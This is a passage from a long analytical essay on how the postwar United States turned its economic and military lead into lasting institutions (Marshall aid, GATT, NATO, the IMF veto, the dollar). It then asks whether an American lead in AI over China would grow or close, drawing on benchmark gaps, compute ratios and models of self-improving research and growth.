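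Washington kept its leverage through *counterpart funds*. When a French farmer bought an American tractor, the farmer paid in francs and the American government paid the manufacturer in dollars. The francs, or an equal sum from the French government, went into an account that France could draw on only with American approval. According to the Congressional Research Service, this helped Washington hold countries to the economic reforms they had promised. In 1948 American officials delayed releasing some of the money to press the French government to control inflation and its deficit.

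The leverage varied by country. France needed the counterpart money for investment, but Britain used most of its share to reduce government debt, so threatening to withhold it would have had less force there. The economists Bradford DeLong and Barry Eichengreen argued in the early 1990s that the plan's largest effect came from its conditions, which moved European governments towards balanced budgets and freer markets. Their argument is plausible for France and Italy but harder to show for Britain.

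The Americans asked the Europeans to draw up a joint programme, and 16 countries founded the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation to manage it. The Americans hoped the organisation would lead to a customs union, but Britain refused to give the organisation real authority, and each government kept a veto.

The Americans also accepted worse treatment for their own exporters. In 1950 they put $350 million into the European Payments Union, whose members settled debts among themselves and lowered barriers to each other's goods while keeping many barriers against American ones. Five years earlier, Washington had demanded that Britain end this kind of discrimination.

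The United States had also offered Marshall aid to the Soviet Union and eastern Europe. Soviet diplomats came to Paris in June 1947 to discuss it but left within a week. Moscow then made Poland and Czechoslovakia stay away because it feared that American money would loosen its control over them. Marshall aid therefore strengthened western Europe but deepened the division of the continent.

### The trade organisation that failed

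The State Department wanted an International Trade Organization to set rules for tariffs, quotas, cartels and commodity agreements. The department could offer access to the American market, because Congress had authorised the president in 1945 to cut tariffs by up to half in return for cuts by other countries.

Negotiators finished the charter for an International Trade Organization at Havana in March 1948, with many exceptions for poor countries and for governments pursuing full employment. American protectionists thought it gave away too much, while many supporters of free trade disliked the exceptions. The United States had written the first draft and spent years negotiating over it, but the Truman administration could not get it through Congress and dropped it at the end of 1950. Toye, in *The International Trade Organization*, blames domestic opposition for most of the failure.

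The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) survived because it required less of its members. Negotiators had designed it as a temporary arrangement to bring tariff cuts into effect while the larger organisation took shape. Truman could join under the powers he already had, without a new vote in Congress. The agreement contained about 45,000 tariff cuts and a rule that a cut offered to one member must generally apply to all.

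Imperial preference remained, though members could not widen it. Will Clayton, the chief American negotiator at Geneva in 1947, was so angry at Britain's small concessions that he recommended suspending the talks with it. His superiors overruled him because they did not want a public quarrel with Britain while they were trying to unite western Europe. The American economy was as strong in 1947 as in 1945, but Washington had less leverage over trade because it now needed allies against Moscow.

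The GATT made an exception for free-trade areas, whose members could abolish tariffs on each other's goods without doing so for everyone else. Chase, in *Multilateralism compromised*, found that American officials wrote this exception to fit a trade treaty they had secretly negotiated with Canada. The treaty never took effect, but the exception is still in the rules, and hundreds of trade agreements now rely on it.

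### NATO and the bases

In January 1948 Bevin called for a union of western Europe and privately urged Washington to support it. Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed a defence treaty in March. That month Norway feared that Moscow would demand a pact, and asked what help it could expect if attacked. The secret talks that led to the North Atlantic Treaty began within weeks.

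The Europeans wanted a promise that the United States would fight. Their own treaty committed each member to give all the military help in its power. The Senate would not accept such a commitment because it wanted Congress to keep the power to declare war. Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty says that an attack on one member is an attack on all, but because of the Senate's objection it leaves each member to take "such action as it deems necessary". Any member could leave after 20 years.

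The North Atlantic Treaty helped the United States secure places from which to fight. Portugal, though a dictatorship, was a founding member largely because it owned the Azores, where aircraft crossing the Atlantic could refuel. Denmark controlled Greenland, and Iceland lay on the route to Europe. The United States reached new agreements with all three countries in 1951 covering its forces there. Norway joined the alliance but refused to allow foreign bases in peacetime, and Washington accepted that.

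The treaty of 1949 created little military organisation. Truman's announcement of the Soviet atomic test helped to overcome opposition to military aid for allies, and Congress approved $1.3 billion. The Korean War, which began in June 1950, had a much larger effect. The allies created a joint command under General Dwight Eisenhower, and Truman sent four more divisions to Europe. The end of the American atomic monopoly had made the allies more anxious for protection, and most of what we now think of as NATO was created after the monopoly ended.

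### Empire by invitation

The Norwegian historian Geir Lundestad argued in *Empire by Invitation?* (1986) that the United States built something like an empire in western Europe between 1945 and 1952, but at the Europeans' invitation. In his account, American influence over the region's economy, defence and politics grew enormously, and most governments there wanted more of it. The British asked for a loan and, through their foreign secretary Ernest Bevin, a military guarantee, while the French asked for coal and credit. These governments often complained that Washington was doing too little.

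Lundestad thought the invitations explained only part of American policy. France had asked for a guarantee against Germany in 1919 and President Wilson had promised one, but the Senate never voted on it. In the late 1940s American leaders had their own reasons to accept, above all fear of Soviet power. The invitations affected how soon the United States became involved and on what terms. They also gave the inviting countries some control, as Norway showed when it refused bases.

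However, an invitation is weaker evidence of consent when it comes from a government that Washington had helped to keep in office. Communist parties, which opposed an American empire, won more than a quarter of the vote in France in 1946 and were also strong in Italy. Before the Italian election of April 1948, Marshall warned that aid would stop if the communists won, and the CIA secretly paid their opponents. Still, the Christian Democrats won almost half the vote in Italy, and Britain's Labour government, which had a large majority of its own, pressed hardest for American involvement.

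### The settlement with Japan

The American army occupied Japan in 1945 after defeating it. Six years later the United States had a very strong bargaining position because it could decide when to end the occupation. John Foster Dulles, Truman's envoy, offered Japan a generous peace treaty, with no limits on its industry and only modest reparations. In return, Prime Minister Shigeru Yoshida agreed to let American forces stay under a separate security treaty. He signed both treaties in San Francisco on 8 September 1951.

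The terms of the security treaty were much less equal than NATO's. American forces could stay indefinitely and help put down riots, according to the Japan Society's *Signing of US-Japan Security Treaty 1951*, and many Japanese complained of "subordinate independence". The United States could use its forces in Japan to defend the country but did not promise to. Japan could not end the treaty alone, because it would expire only when both governments judged that other arrangements had made the area secure, according to the text in "The World and Japan" Database (1951).

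Washington also dictated part of Japan's foreign policy. According to the History News Network, Yoshida had to promise a peace treaty with the Nationalist government in Taiwan, or the occupation would continue.

But Dulles failed to get the large Japanese army he wanted, because Yoshida refused to rearm on that scale. His refusal kept military spending low while the economy recovered. According to the Tokyo Foundation, the older interpretation was that Yoshida had made a shrewd economic choice. Since the 1990s, Japanese historians have paid more attention to how far he gave way to American demands for free use of the bases. Both interpretations fit the bargain, in which Japan gave up control over American forces but still set its own budget.

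Other countries had to accept the peace too. According to EBSCO, Australia, New Zealand and the Philippines had fought Japan and disliked such lenient terms, so the United States won their support by signing security treaties that promised to help defend them in future wars.

In 1960 the United States and Japan replaced their security treaty. The new treaty committed the United States to defend Japan, dropped the clause on riots and let either side leave on a year's notice after ten years. The United States gave up the most one-sided terms of the old treaty after large protests in Japan, but kept its bases.

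### Which of them needed a technological lead?

Of these institutions, only NATO depended on the bomb, and only in part. In 1949 the United States had few combat troops in Europe, so its guarantee relied heavily on the threat of atomic attack. The treaty with Japan came after the atomic monopoly had ended and relied mainly on the occupation. Marshall aid and the GATT owed something to the older American lead in mass production. The IMF and the British loan depended on gold and dollars, though American industry had earned much of the gold.

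| Arrangement | Lead used | Main concession | Need for a technological lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF and World Bank, 1944–45 | Most of the world's monetary gold | Years of exchange controls; limits on dollar purchases if dollars ran short | Indirect |
| British loan, 1945–46, which helped bring Britain into the IMF | Dollars that no other lender could supply | Interest waiver; no cap on payments to sterling creditors | Indirect |
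| GATT, 1947 | Access to the largest market | Imperial preference survived | Partial: mass production |
| Marshall aid and the European organisation that managed it, 1948 | Dollars, food and machinery | Grants; discrimination against American goods | Partial: mass production |
| NATO, 1949 | Military protection, including the bomb | A lasting commitment to defend Europe; no peacetime bases in Norway | Partial: atomic weapons |
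| Security treaty with Japan, 1951 | Control of an occupied country | A generous peace; little Japanese rearmament; guarantees to three other countries | Slight |

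## Whether the institutions outlived the power behind them

The survival of the IMF, the World Bank, NATO and the trade rules of 1947 is weaker evidence of institutional lock-in than it looks, because the United States is still powerful. It produces about 26 per cent of the world's output at market exchange rates, well below its share in 1960 but close to its share in 1980.

The institutions have outlasted American predominance, but they have not yet had to survive without a strong United States. The political scientists G. John Ikenberry and Robert Keohane give different reasons why the institutions might. Their main opponents are realists, who explain world politics by the distribution of power among states and think American power achieved what institutions get credit for.

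### Ikenberry's bargain

In *After Victory* (2001), Ikenberry asks what a state does with the sudden power it gains from winning a major war. It can dominate the other states, it can go home and leave them to their quarrels, or it can try to found an order that they accept. He argues that the third course can pay best, by the following steps:

1. The victor knows that its advantage will shrink. It would rather have favourable rules for decades than win every dispute for a few years.
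2. Weaker states fear that it will dominate or abandon them. If they expect it to decline, they also have a reason to wait for a better deal, so it has to offer them something now.
3. It offers limits on its own power. It agrees to follow common rules, to consult its partners and to stay involved.
4. In return, the others commit themselves to the order while the victor is still strong enough to shape the terms.
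5. Governments, companies and armies then adapt to the order, which makes it more costly to leave. By the time the victor has weakened, its partners have a great deal invested in the arrangements.

Ikenberry compares the result to a constitution. The winner of an election in a stable democracy cannot abolish the opposition, so the losers can safely accept defeat. In the same way, international rules can "limit the returns to power", meaning what a state can gain simply by being strong, so weaker states risk less by joining.

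The bargain is easier to reach when the victor is much stronger than other states and when the states involved are democracies. A large gap in power gives the victor more to offer and makes other states keener to restrain it. A democracy's promises are easier to trust because foreign governments can follow its debates, lobby its legislature and see a change of policy coming. Britain led the victors in 1815, but its proposal for a general security guarantee failed, mainly because states such as Tsar Alexander's Russia could not make binding commitments. In 1945 the gap in power was larger and the main partners were democracies.

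The argument also underrates a disadvantage of openness. Voters can replace a government that made a promise with one that dislikes it, and foreigners can anticipate that too. Ikenberry warned in *After Victory* that institutional restraints had made American power durable and acceptable. The military historian Alex Roland, reviewing the book in late 2002, read the warning as a caution to President George W. Bush, who was then talking of acting alone. In *Reflections on After Victory* (2019), Ikenberry wrote that the book seemed to come from a different era, and described the first Trump administration's policy as a "radical assault" on the postwar order. His theory better explains why weaker partners would stay in an order than why its founder would.

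### Keohane's cheaper agreements

In *After Hegemony* (1984), Keohane argued that governments keep international institutions because the institutions make agreements easier to reach. Members know the rules, officials meet regularly and learn what their counterparts are likely to do, and each new deal can build on earlier ones. This explanation does not require a leader that restrains itself.

One shared agreement can replace a large number of separate treaties. The 23 countries that concluded the trade agreement of 1947 would have needed 253 treaties to cover every pair, and the 166 members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) would need 13,695. Even a government that dislikes some of the rules may prefer keeping them to starting again.

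Keohane also explains why a government might obey a rule that hurts it. Suppose American makers of nuts and bolts want import quotas that would break the rules of the trade agreement. The quotas might be worthwhile on their own, but other members could respond by closing their markets to American semiconductors. Formal punishment is only a small part of why governments comply. When Keohane wrote, members had used the agreement's provisions for retaliation only once, without much effect. He put more weight on reputation and on the fact that governments deal with each other over many issues at once.

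Keohane's most important claim here is that institutions are easier to maintain than to create. Founding one takes a great deal of effort, often by a hegemon, and its members lose the benefits of that effort if they abandon the institution. Keohane borrowed a model of companies that fix prices together, in which both high and low levels of cooperation tend to continue. It takes much worse conditions to break up a working group than to stop one from forming. He therefore expected a long delay between the decline of American power and the breakdown of the institutions.

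If he is right, a state needs a lead only while founding the institution. But an institution that outlasts the lead may not last forever, and even if it does, it may stop favouring its founder. The United States has kept at least one of its privileges at the IMF.

### The IMF veto

According to the figures in Leech's *Power Relations in the International Monetary Fund* (1998), the United States had 33 per cent of the IMF's votes in 1946, far more than it needed to block decisions that required an 80 per cent majority. Its share was larger than planned because the Soviet Union and several other countries had not joined. That share fell as new members joined and other economies grew.

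The Europeans, not the Americans, first asked for a higher voting threshold. In 1966 and 1967 the IMF's members were negotiating over special drawing rights, a reserve asset that the Fund can create and distribute to its members. Mountford (2008), in *The Historical Development of IMF Governance*, reports that the European countries insisted that doing so require an 85 per cent majority, so that together they could block it. The change took effect in 1969.

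Within ten years the United States itself needed the higher threshold to keep its veto over changes to the IMF's articles. In 1976 members agreed to raise quotas in a way that would cut the American share from 22.9 to 21.5 per cent. Counting the 250 basic votes that each of the 128 members held, the American share of the votes would fall from about 20.7 per cent to just under 20, slightly too little to block a change that needed an 80 per cent majority. An amendment in 1978 raised the required majority to 85 per cent.

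| Year | American share of votes | Majority needed to amend the articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 33% | 80% |
| 1976 | 20.7% | 80% |
| 1978 | Just under 20% | 85% |
| 1996 | 18% | 85% |
| 1999 | 17.6% | 85% |
| 2015 | 16.75% | 85% |
| Since 2016 | 16.5% | 85% |

The 1978 amendment also added 39 types of decision to the 18 that already required special majorities. Mountford explains many of these as safeguards that the Europeans, the developing countries and the United States each wanted against the others. The American veto therefore survived partly because the same rule gave other groups vetoes too.

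The system is hard to change because a member can gain voting share only if others lose it. Van Houtven's *Governance of the IMF* (2002) calculates that on average about 70 per cent of each increase in quotas has gone to all members in proportion to their existing quotas. Proportional increases do not raise the share of a country whose economy has outgrown its quota.

China now produces about 17 per cent of the world's output at market exchange rates but has only about 6 per cent of the votes in the IMF. Applying the formula of the 2010 reform again would reportedly give China over seven percentage points more and take about 2.5 from the United States, according to GlobalCapital's *IMF must rebalance vote shares to avoid division*. That would leave the United States with about 14 per cent, too little to keep its veto. A review that ended in early 2020 failed to change the shares because Washington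 objected, in large part to limit China's influence, as ECIPE's *The Tragedy of International Organizations in a World Order in Turmoil* argues. In December 2023 members approved a 50 per cent increase in every member's quota, which leaves the shares unchanged.

In 1943 Keynes pointed out that an 80 per cent rule would hinder changes the United States wanted as much as it helped the country block changes it disliked. Events proved him right. In 1994 developing countries blocked a proposal by the industrial countries to give special drawing rights only to new members. Three years later the governors approved a compromise, which Washington then held up for more than a decade. The United States can still block changes at the Fund, but that power is worth less than the influence it had there in 1946.

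The American veto at the IMF also cannot stop other countries from setting up their own institutions. Congress took five years to approve the IMF's modest 2010 reform. During the delay China set up the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, and Britain, Germany and France joined it against American advice. China has about 26 per cent of the votes at the new bank, enough to block major decisions, which need 75 per cent.

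### The dollar

People use the dollar today because other people do, not because a treaty requires it. Suppose a Chilean company needs won to buy machinery from South Korea. Few people want to exchange pesos for won directly, so a bank might charge 1 per cent for doing it. If changing pesos into dollars and dollars into won costs 0.1 per cent each time, the company saves money by going through the dollar. Its trades also add to the volume in both dollar markets, which makes them slightly cheaper for the next customer. In practice, the dollar is on one side of nearly nine in ten currency trades.

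Companies that earn dollars also borrow in dollars, so their central banks keep dollars in reserve in case those companies or their banks run short. A government that switched to another currency alone would pay more for most transactions, even if everyone would be equally well off after switching together.

The dollar made up about 57 per cent of the world's foreign exchange reserves at the end of 2025, more than double the American share of world output. The euro had about 20 per cent and the Chinese yuan about 2 per cent. The dollar's share has declined slowly from 71 per cent in 1999, and much of the difference has gone into smaller currencies such as the Canadian and Australian dollars. Central banks have also bought a lot of gold since 2022, when western governments froze Russia's reserves. Using the dollar to coerce some countries gives others a reason to move away from it, even though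 doing so is difficult.

A reserve currency can keep its position long after its country loses its economic lead, as the British pound did. The American economy overtook Britain's in the nineteenth century, but central banks held more of their foreign exchange reserves in pounds than in dollars until the mid-1950s. Some had no choice, because their pounds were blocked sterling balances from the war, which they could not freely convert into other currencies. By the early 1970s the pound made up less than a tenth of foreign exchange reserves.

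The dollar's position rests on practical advantages as well as habit. The United States has the world's largest market in safe government bonds and lets foreigners move money in and out freely. China restricts such movements, and the euro area has no common bond market of similar size. If a rival currency offered the same advantages, the dollar's share might fall faster than it has so far.

### The realist reply

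John Mearsheimer made the most direct attack on theories like Keohane's in "The False Promise of International Institutions" (1994). He argued that institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power and have little influence of their own. On his account, western Europe was at peace during the Cold War because two superpowers balanced each other there and American troops protected one side. NATO was the tool the United States used for this, and the treaty would not protect anyone if the Americans lost interest.

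Randall Schweller, in a 2001 review of Ikenberry's book, doubted that institutions can bind the state that most needs binding. A country strong enough to found an international order is usually strong enough to ignore its rules when they become burdensome. Weaker countries may accept its promises of restraint because they have no alternative, rather than because they believe them. If so, Ikenberry has one of his conditions backwards, because a larger gap in power makes the leader's promise less credible.

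Graham Allison argues in "The Myth of the Liberal Order" (2018) that the order was largely a by-product of the contest with Moscow. In his account, American leaders built alliances to protect their own country's safety and freedom from the Soviet threat. He credits the long peace between great powers first to the dangerous balance between the two sides, and then to a short period of American dominance.

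Patrick Porter, a British scholar of strategy, adds in *The False Promise of Liberal Order* (2020) that the United States often got its way by force and threats. It helped to overthrow elected governments in Iran and Guatemala, and it broke rules that it expected others to follow. It also put pressure on allies, as in the Suez crisis. When Britain and France invaded Egypt in 1956, the pound came under pressure, and the United States opposed IMF help for Britain until Britain agreed to withdraw. The Fund lent Britain the money soon afterwards. Britain was a member of the Fund and had helped to design it, but this did not protect it from the United States, the Fund's largest shareholder.

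The strongest evidence for the realists is the contrast between 1919 and 1945. Both times, the United States was a democracy with a large economic lead, and European governments wanted its commitment. Ikenberry blames the failure in 1919 largely on Woodrow Wilson's stubbornness and on missed opportunities. A realist has a simpler explanation, that there was no Soviet threat in 1919 to keep the Americans in Europe. Ikenberry concedes that the Cold War makes it hard to measure what the institutions contributed.

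But the Soviet threat cannot explain everything, because the monetary rules came before the Cold War. In their 1995 reply to Mearsheimer, Keohane and Martin asked why governments would put so much money and effort into institutions that make no difference.

By comparison, the Soviet Union's military alliance, the Warsaw Pact, and its trading bloc, Comecon, both dissolved in the summer of 1991, less than two years after Moscow stopped using force to keep eastern European governments in power. Most of their European members later joined NATO. Coercion was part of the American order too, but if that order had rested mainly on coercion, it would probably have been less attractive to countries that had just escaped such an order.

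### The end of gold convertibility

On 15 August 1971 President Richard Nixon, without asking the IMF's permission, stopped exchanging foreign governments' dollars for gold. By then those governments held several times as many dollars as the American gold stock could cover. Nixon also put a temporary 10 per cent surcharge on imports to force other countries to raise the value of their currencies. His treasury secretary, John Connally, told European officials that the dollar was "our currency, but it's your problem".

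The promise to convert dollars into gold was central to the monetary order, and the United States broke it in 1971, once it became too expensive to keep. Realists would expect this. It is harder for Ikenberry's theory to explain, because the theory expects the leading state to accept short-term losses to preserve the order. Keohane notes that the United States had followed rules that limited its freedom for some years before 1971, so the rules had some influence.

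Later events fit Keohane better. Governments tried to restore fixed exchange rates in December 1971 and gave up in March 1973, but they kept the IMF. They used it to negotiate a new monetary system, partly because the Americans thought Europeans had too many seats in the alternative forum, a smaller group of rich countries. The talks failed to produce a complete system, but the 1978 amendment legalized floating exchange rates and gave the IMF the job of monitoring its members' policies. Trade also kept growing. According to the figures Keohane had, the volume of exports from industrial countries fell only in the recessions of 1975 and 1982–83.

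Another explanation, from Bailin's *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony*, is that a group of great powers took over the leading role from the United States in the mid-1970s. Finance ministers from the United States, Britain, France and West Germany began meeting privately in March 1973, and the meetings grew into the Group of Seven. If Bailin is right, the order still needed concentrated power, but one country did not have to hold all of it. However, nearly all the Group's members were American allies, so the United States had not given up much control.

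Keohane published in 1984 and Ikenberry in 2001, and both built their theories partly to explain what had already happened, so later events are a fairer test of them.

### NATO without the Soviet Union

In "Back to the Future" (1990), Mearsheimer predicted that the end of the Cold War would remove NATO's purpose. He thought NATO might survive formally but would stop working as an alliance, and that European countries would return to the rivalries of earlier centuries. Other realists expected Europe and Japan to form a coalition against the United States, since nothing else now limited its power.

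For more than twenty years after the Soviet collapse, NATO held together and expanded. It had 16 members in 1991 and has 32 now. It fought its first wars, in Bosnia and Kosovo, after the Soviet Union had gone. No western European country armed itself against Germany or the United States. Ikenberry argues that the allies stayed because NATO had always tied the United States to Europe and reassured Germany's neighbours, as well as opposing the Soviet Union. Roland likewise attributes NATO's enlargement more to its usefulness as an institution than to military need.

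Ikenberry also thinks that Western institutions made the Cold War easier to end. In his view, Soviet leaders could accept a united Germany inside NATO because the alliance would restrain it. They may have found that reassuring, but they also needed German loans and had few ways to stop unification.

Realists have since explained NATO's survival by saying that the United States wanted to keep its influence in Europe and was strong enough to do so. This is plausible, but a realist can attribute an institution's collapse to lost power and its survival to continuing power, so the explanation needs a way to tell in advance which will happen.

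The alliance's more recent growth supports the realists without that difficulty. Finland and Sweden stayed out throughout the Cold War, but Finland joined in 2023 and Sweden in 2024 because Russia had invaded Ukraine. Once the threat had changed their minds, NATO's existing headquarters, standards and joint exercises made joining much easier than setting up a new alliance, as Keohane would expect.

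### Iraq

The Iraq War tested the claim that institutions restrain the leader. In early 2003 the United States failed to get the UN Security Council to authorise an invasion. France and Germany opposed it openly, and Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops attack from its territory. The United States invaded in March anyway. The invasion is a very clear example of Schweller's argument, because the United States, at the height of its power, ignored a body it had helped to found.

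Ignoring the Security Council did cost the United States money. Other countries paid about $54 billion of the $61 billion cost of the 1991 Gulf War, which the Council had authorised. The United States paid for most of the Iraq War, spending more than $800 billion. The lack of a UN mandate was only one reason for the difference. In 1991 Iraq had just seized Kuwait and seemed to threaten Saudi Arabia, so the Gulf states and Japan, which depended on the region's oil, had much more reason to contribute.

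The quarrel did not break up the order either. NATO took over command of the international force in Afghanistan that August, which included French and German troops, and France returned to the alliance's military command in 2009. The allies that refused to join the war stayed in the alliance and did not form another one against Washington. That is roughly what Ikenberry's theory implies about followers, though the theory was much less accurate about the leader.

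### Tariffs and withdrawals

In April 2025 President Trump announced a tariff of 10 per cent on most imports and much higher rates for dozens of countries. The average American tariff rose to its highest level since the 1930s. The new rates broke two central rules of the postwar trade system, that members keep tariffs within the limits they have promised and treat each other equally. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind many of the tariffs did not authorise them, and Trump quickly announced new ones under a different law.

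By Keohane's reasoning, other governments should have punished the United States for this on other issues, but few did. China retaliated with tariffs and limits on exports of rare earths, which are metals that American manufacturers need, and Washington soon cut its tariff from a peak of 145 per cent. The European Union accepted a tariff of 15 per cent on most of its goods and agreed to remove its own duties on American industrial products. Japan accepted the same rate and promised $550 billion in investment. Both rely on American forces for their defence, and European officials worried openly about losing American support for Ukraine. A realist would expect this pattern, since the country that could hurt the United States resisted and those that needed its protection mostly gave way.

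But other countries did not copy the Americans. The WTO estimated in 2025 that about 72 per cent of world trade in goods still followed its rule of equal treatment, down from about 80 per cent. The WTO's court of appeal had already stopped working in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. The European Union, China, Brazil and others set up a substitute among themselves the following year, and Japan joined later. This is some of the best evidence for Keohane, because these countries still valued the rules after the state that had done most to create them stopped supporting them.

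The American withdrawals follow a pattern too. The United States has mostly left bodies in which it had no special privileges. On his first day back in office, Trump ordered the country out of the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement, and both departures took effect in January 2026. That month he also ordered the country to withdraw from 66 more international bodies, about half of them part of the United Nations, including the treaty that underlies all UN climate talks. The list did not include the IMF and the World Bank, where the United States can veto major changes, or NATO, for which it provides the supreme commander and most of the nuclear forces.

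If that pattern continues, a founder's privileges may keep it from leaving. Ikenberry's theory leaves out this effect and is about how limits on the leader reassure its partners. China and other members who want a fairer distribution of votes at the IMF would have to weigh the risk that the United States might leave if it lost some of its privileges.

NATO has come under strain even though it is not on the list. In June 2025 the allies promised to raise spending on defence and related needs to 5 per cent of output by 2035, largely to satisfy Trump. In January 2026 he threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his demand for Greenland, a territory of Denmark, which is a founding member of NATO. He dropped the threat within days, after talks with NATO's secretary general. In December 2023 Congress passed a law that forbids a president to leave NATO without the approval of Congress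 or of two thirds of the Senate. The law cannot make a president defend an ally, because Article 5 lets each member decide how to respond to an attack.

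## Whether an AI lead grows or closes

On the broadest measure available, Chinese AI models have been about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months. Negotiators took about seven months to complete the 1947 trade agreement, so a leader that wanted to settle new rules while ahead would have very little time unless its lead grew.

### The gap in 2026

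These figures come from Epoch AI, a research institute that combines the results of many tests into one score for each model. The lag is the time since an American model first reached the best Chinese model's current score. In December 2025, for example, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6, slightly below the 146.8 of OpenAI's o3, which had come out in April. Each score has a margin of error, and the range for DeepSeek-V3.2, 141 to 147, is wide enough to change the lag by several months in either direction.

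Epoch AI also compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which customers can use only through a company's own service. It found that the best open models of early 2026 were four months behind on average, while its earlier estimate was three. Most of the leading open models are Chinese, so China's own lag in early 2026 was probably no more than four months.

The lag is longer in cyber security. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open model in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. When the American government tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025, it also found the largest gaps in cyber security and software engineering. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the general lag in late 2026 at six and a half months, close to the lower end of Amodei's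 estimate in November.

Score comparisons suggest a much smaller gap. Bloomberg Intelligence put China's shortfall at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run China Daily, gave a figure of about 3 per cent in October.

Easy tests may be part of the reason. *La IA china acorta distancias* (El Financiero, 2026) describes a test in which Bloomberg Businessweek asked seven models to build an online shop for a fictional coffee company. Most of them got every function to work. The job cost $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5, $11.91 with Moonshot's Kimi K3 and $4.08 with Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max. This is good evidence that Chinese models are cheaper for a job that most models can do, but it cannot show which model would manage a harder one.

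By late November the gap looked wider. The company Artificial Analysis scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47, according to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* in Tom's Hardware. Some of the difference came from new tests on which Chinese models do worse, such as one that measures how often a model invents facts. Tom's Hardware also reports an estimate that the lag could reach nine months.

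Published figures probably understate the American lead. American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese ones tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to Epoch's figure for this reason. Developers can also train their models for well-known public tests. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests, and suggests the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. The figures could also err in the other direction, because outside testers often run open models through hosting companies that may degrade their performance.

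All these estimates measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 distinguishes this backward-looking gap from the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. A Chinese model might match the best American model of six months ago, but if Chinese developers progressed half as fast as American developers had, they would need a year to match today's best American model.

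A lag that stays the same in months can also matter more if progress speeds up. If an ability doubles every 14 months, a rival seven months behind has about 70 per cent of the leader's ability. If it doubles every three and a half months, the same rival has a quarter.

### What an advantage in chips is worth

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has estimated how far ahead American laboratories should be, given their chips. According to IFP figures reported by ChinaTalk, the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. At the rate past models improved with compute, this would amount to a lead of about 13 months. IFP thinks distillation cuts that lead in half, which brings it close to the one Epoch measures.

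The American advantage is smaller when the comparison covers whole countries. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the American share of AI compute at 77 per cent and the Chinese share at 12 per cent, a ratio of about six to one.

If a compute advantage of 16 to one produces a lead of 13 months, each doubling of the ratio adds a little over three months. Cutting off half of China's remaining compute would therefore extend the lead by only about three months. The elevenfold advantage that Anthropic hopes to secure would produce a lead of about 11 months, just short of the 12 to 24 it wants by 2028. A lead of 24 months would require an advantage of about 170 to one, unless American companies also stopped Chinese laboratories from copying.

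This result depends heavily on how quickly a given model becomes easier to match, and that rate is poorly known. If the cost of training a given model falls fourfold each year, as Amodei guesses, an elevenfold advantage in chips gives a lead of 21 months. IFP's figures imply that a follower catches up much faster, as if the compute needed to match a given model fell about thirteenfold each year. In both cases, the lead grows much more slowly than the advantage in chips.

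### Whether AI research can feed itself

A lead in compute could also compound, both through the extra experiments that Anthropic counts on and because companies can spend the revenue from better models on more chips. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours, so the American companies have far more to reinvest. Another, faster feedback loop begins when AI starts to do some of the research.

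Suppose AI did all the research at one laboratory. Each time better software doubled what the laboratory got out of its chips, the laboratory could do twice as much research with them. But researchers make the easy discoveries first, so each doubling takes more work than the last. If it takes less than twice as much work, the next doubling arrives sooner, and progress accelerates without any new chips. If it takes more than twice as much, progress slows.

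Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If each doubling needs 1.6 times as much work as the one before, the next three take 4.8, 3.8 and 3.1 months. If each needs 2.5 times as much, the next three take 7.5, 9.4 and 11.7 months.

Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that this loop was not yet self-sustaining. AI can speed up research a good deal before the loop sustains itself, but any work that people still have to do limits the gain. If AI did four fifths of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only five times as fast.

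Even a self-sustaining loop would widen the gap between countries only if the follower could not soon start its own. AI research is mostly software work, and ChinaTalk finds that Chinese models are closest to American ones in agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests programs over many steps without help. China therefore nearly has the tool that automated research needs most. But automated researchers also need chips to run experiments, and the United States has a very large advantage in chips. Self-improving AI would favour the United States if experiments turn out to be the bottleneck, but China could follow within months if the bottleneck is programming.

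### Could one country outgrow the rest?

A lead in AI could also grow through the wider economy. Tom Davidson, who studies the consequences of advanced AI, makes this argument in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), and calls his conclusions tentative.

In recent history rich economies have grown at fairly steady percentage rates, so their relative sizes have changed slowly. Owners can reinvest their profits in machines, but they cannot manufacture workers. AGI and capable robots would let them manufacture artificial workers, whose output would pay for more such workers, who would produce still more. Davidson thinks this could bring superexponential growth, in which the percentage rate keeps rising, although he notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth that much.

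In his formula, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. Output is then inversely proportional to the time left before a *singularity*, the date at which the formula would make output infinite. No real economy could reach infinite output, but the formula shows how a gap between economies changes before that date.

The table is an illustration, not a forecast. It gives the leader's output as a multiple of the output of a rival exactly one year behind on the same path. The first column of results uses a steeper curve than Davidson's, with output proportional to the time left raised to the power of −2.

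| Time left for the leader | Power of −2 | Davidson's formula | Steady growth of 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.21 | 1.1 | 1.03 |
| 1 year | 4 | 2 | 1.03 |
| A tenth of a year | 121 | 11 | 1.03 |

The rival makes no mistakes here and never falls more than a year behind. Its share shrinks because a year's growth becomes enormous.

Physical limits would stop this well before the last row, where the economy on the steeper curve would have to double in 11 days. Power stations and chip factories take time to build, even with robots. Metals have to be mined, and machines need energy and give off heat that has to dissipate.

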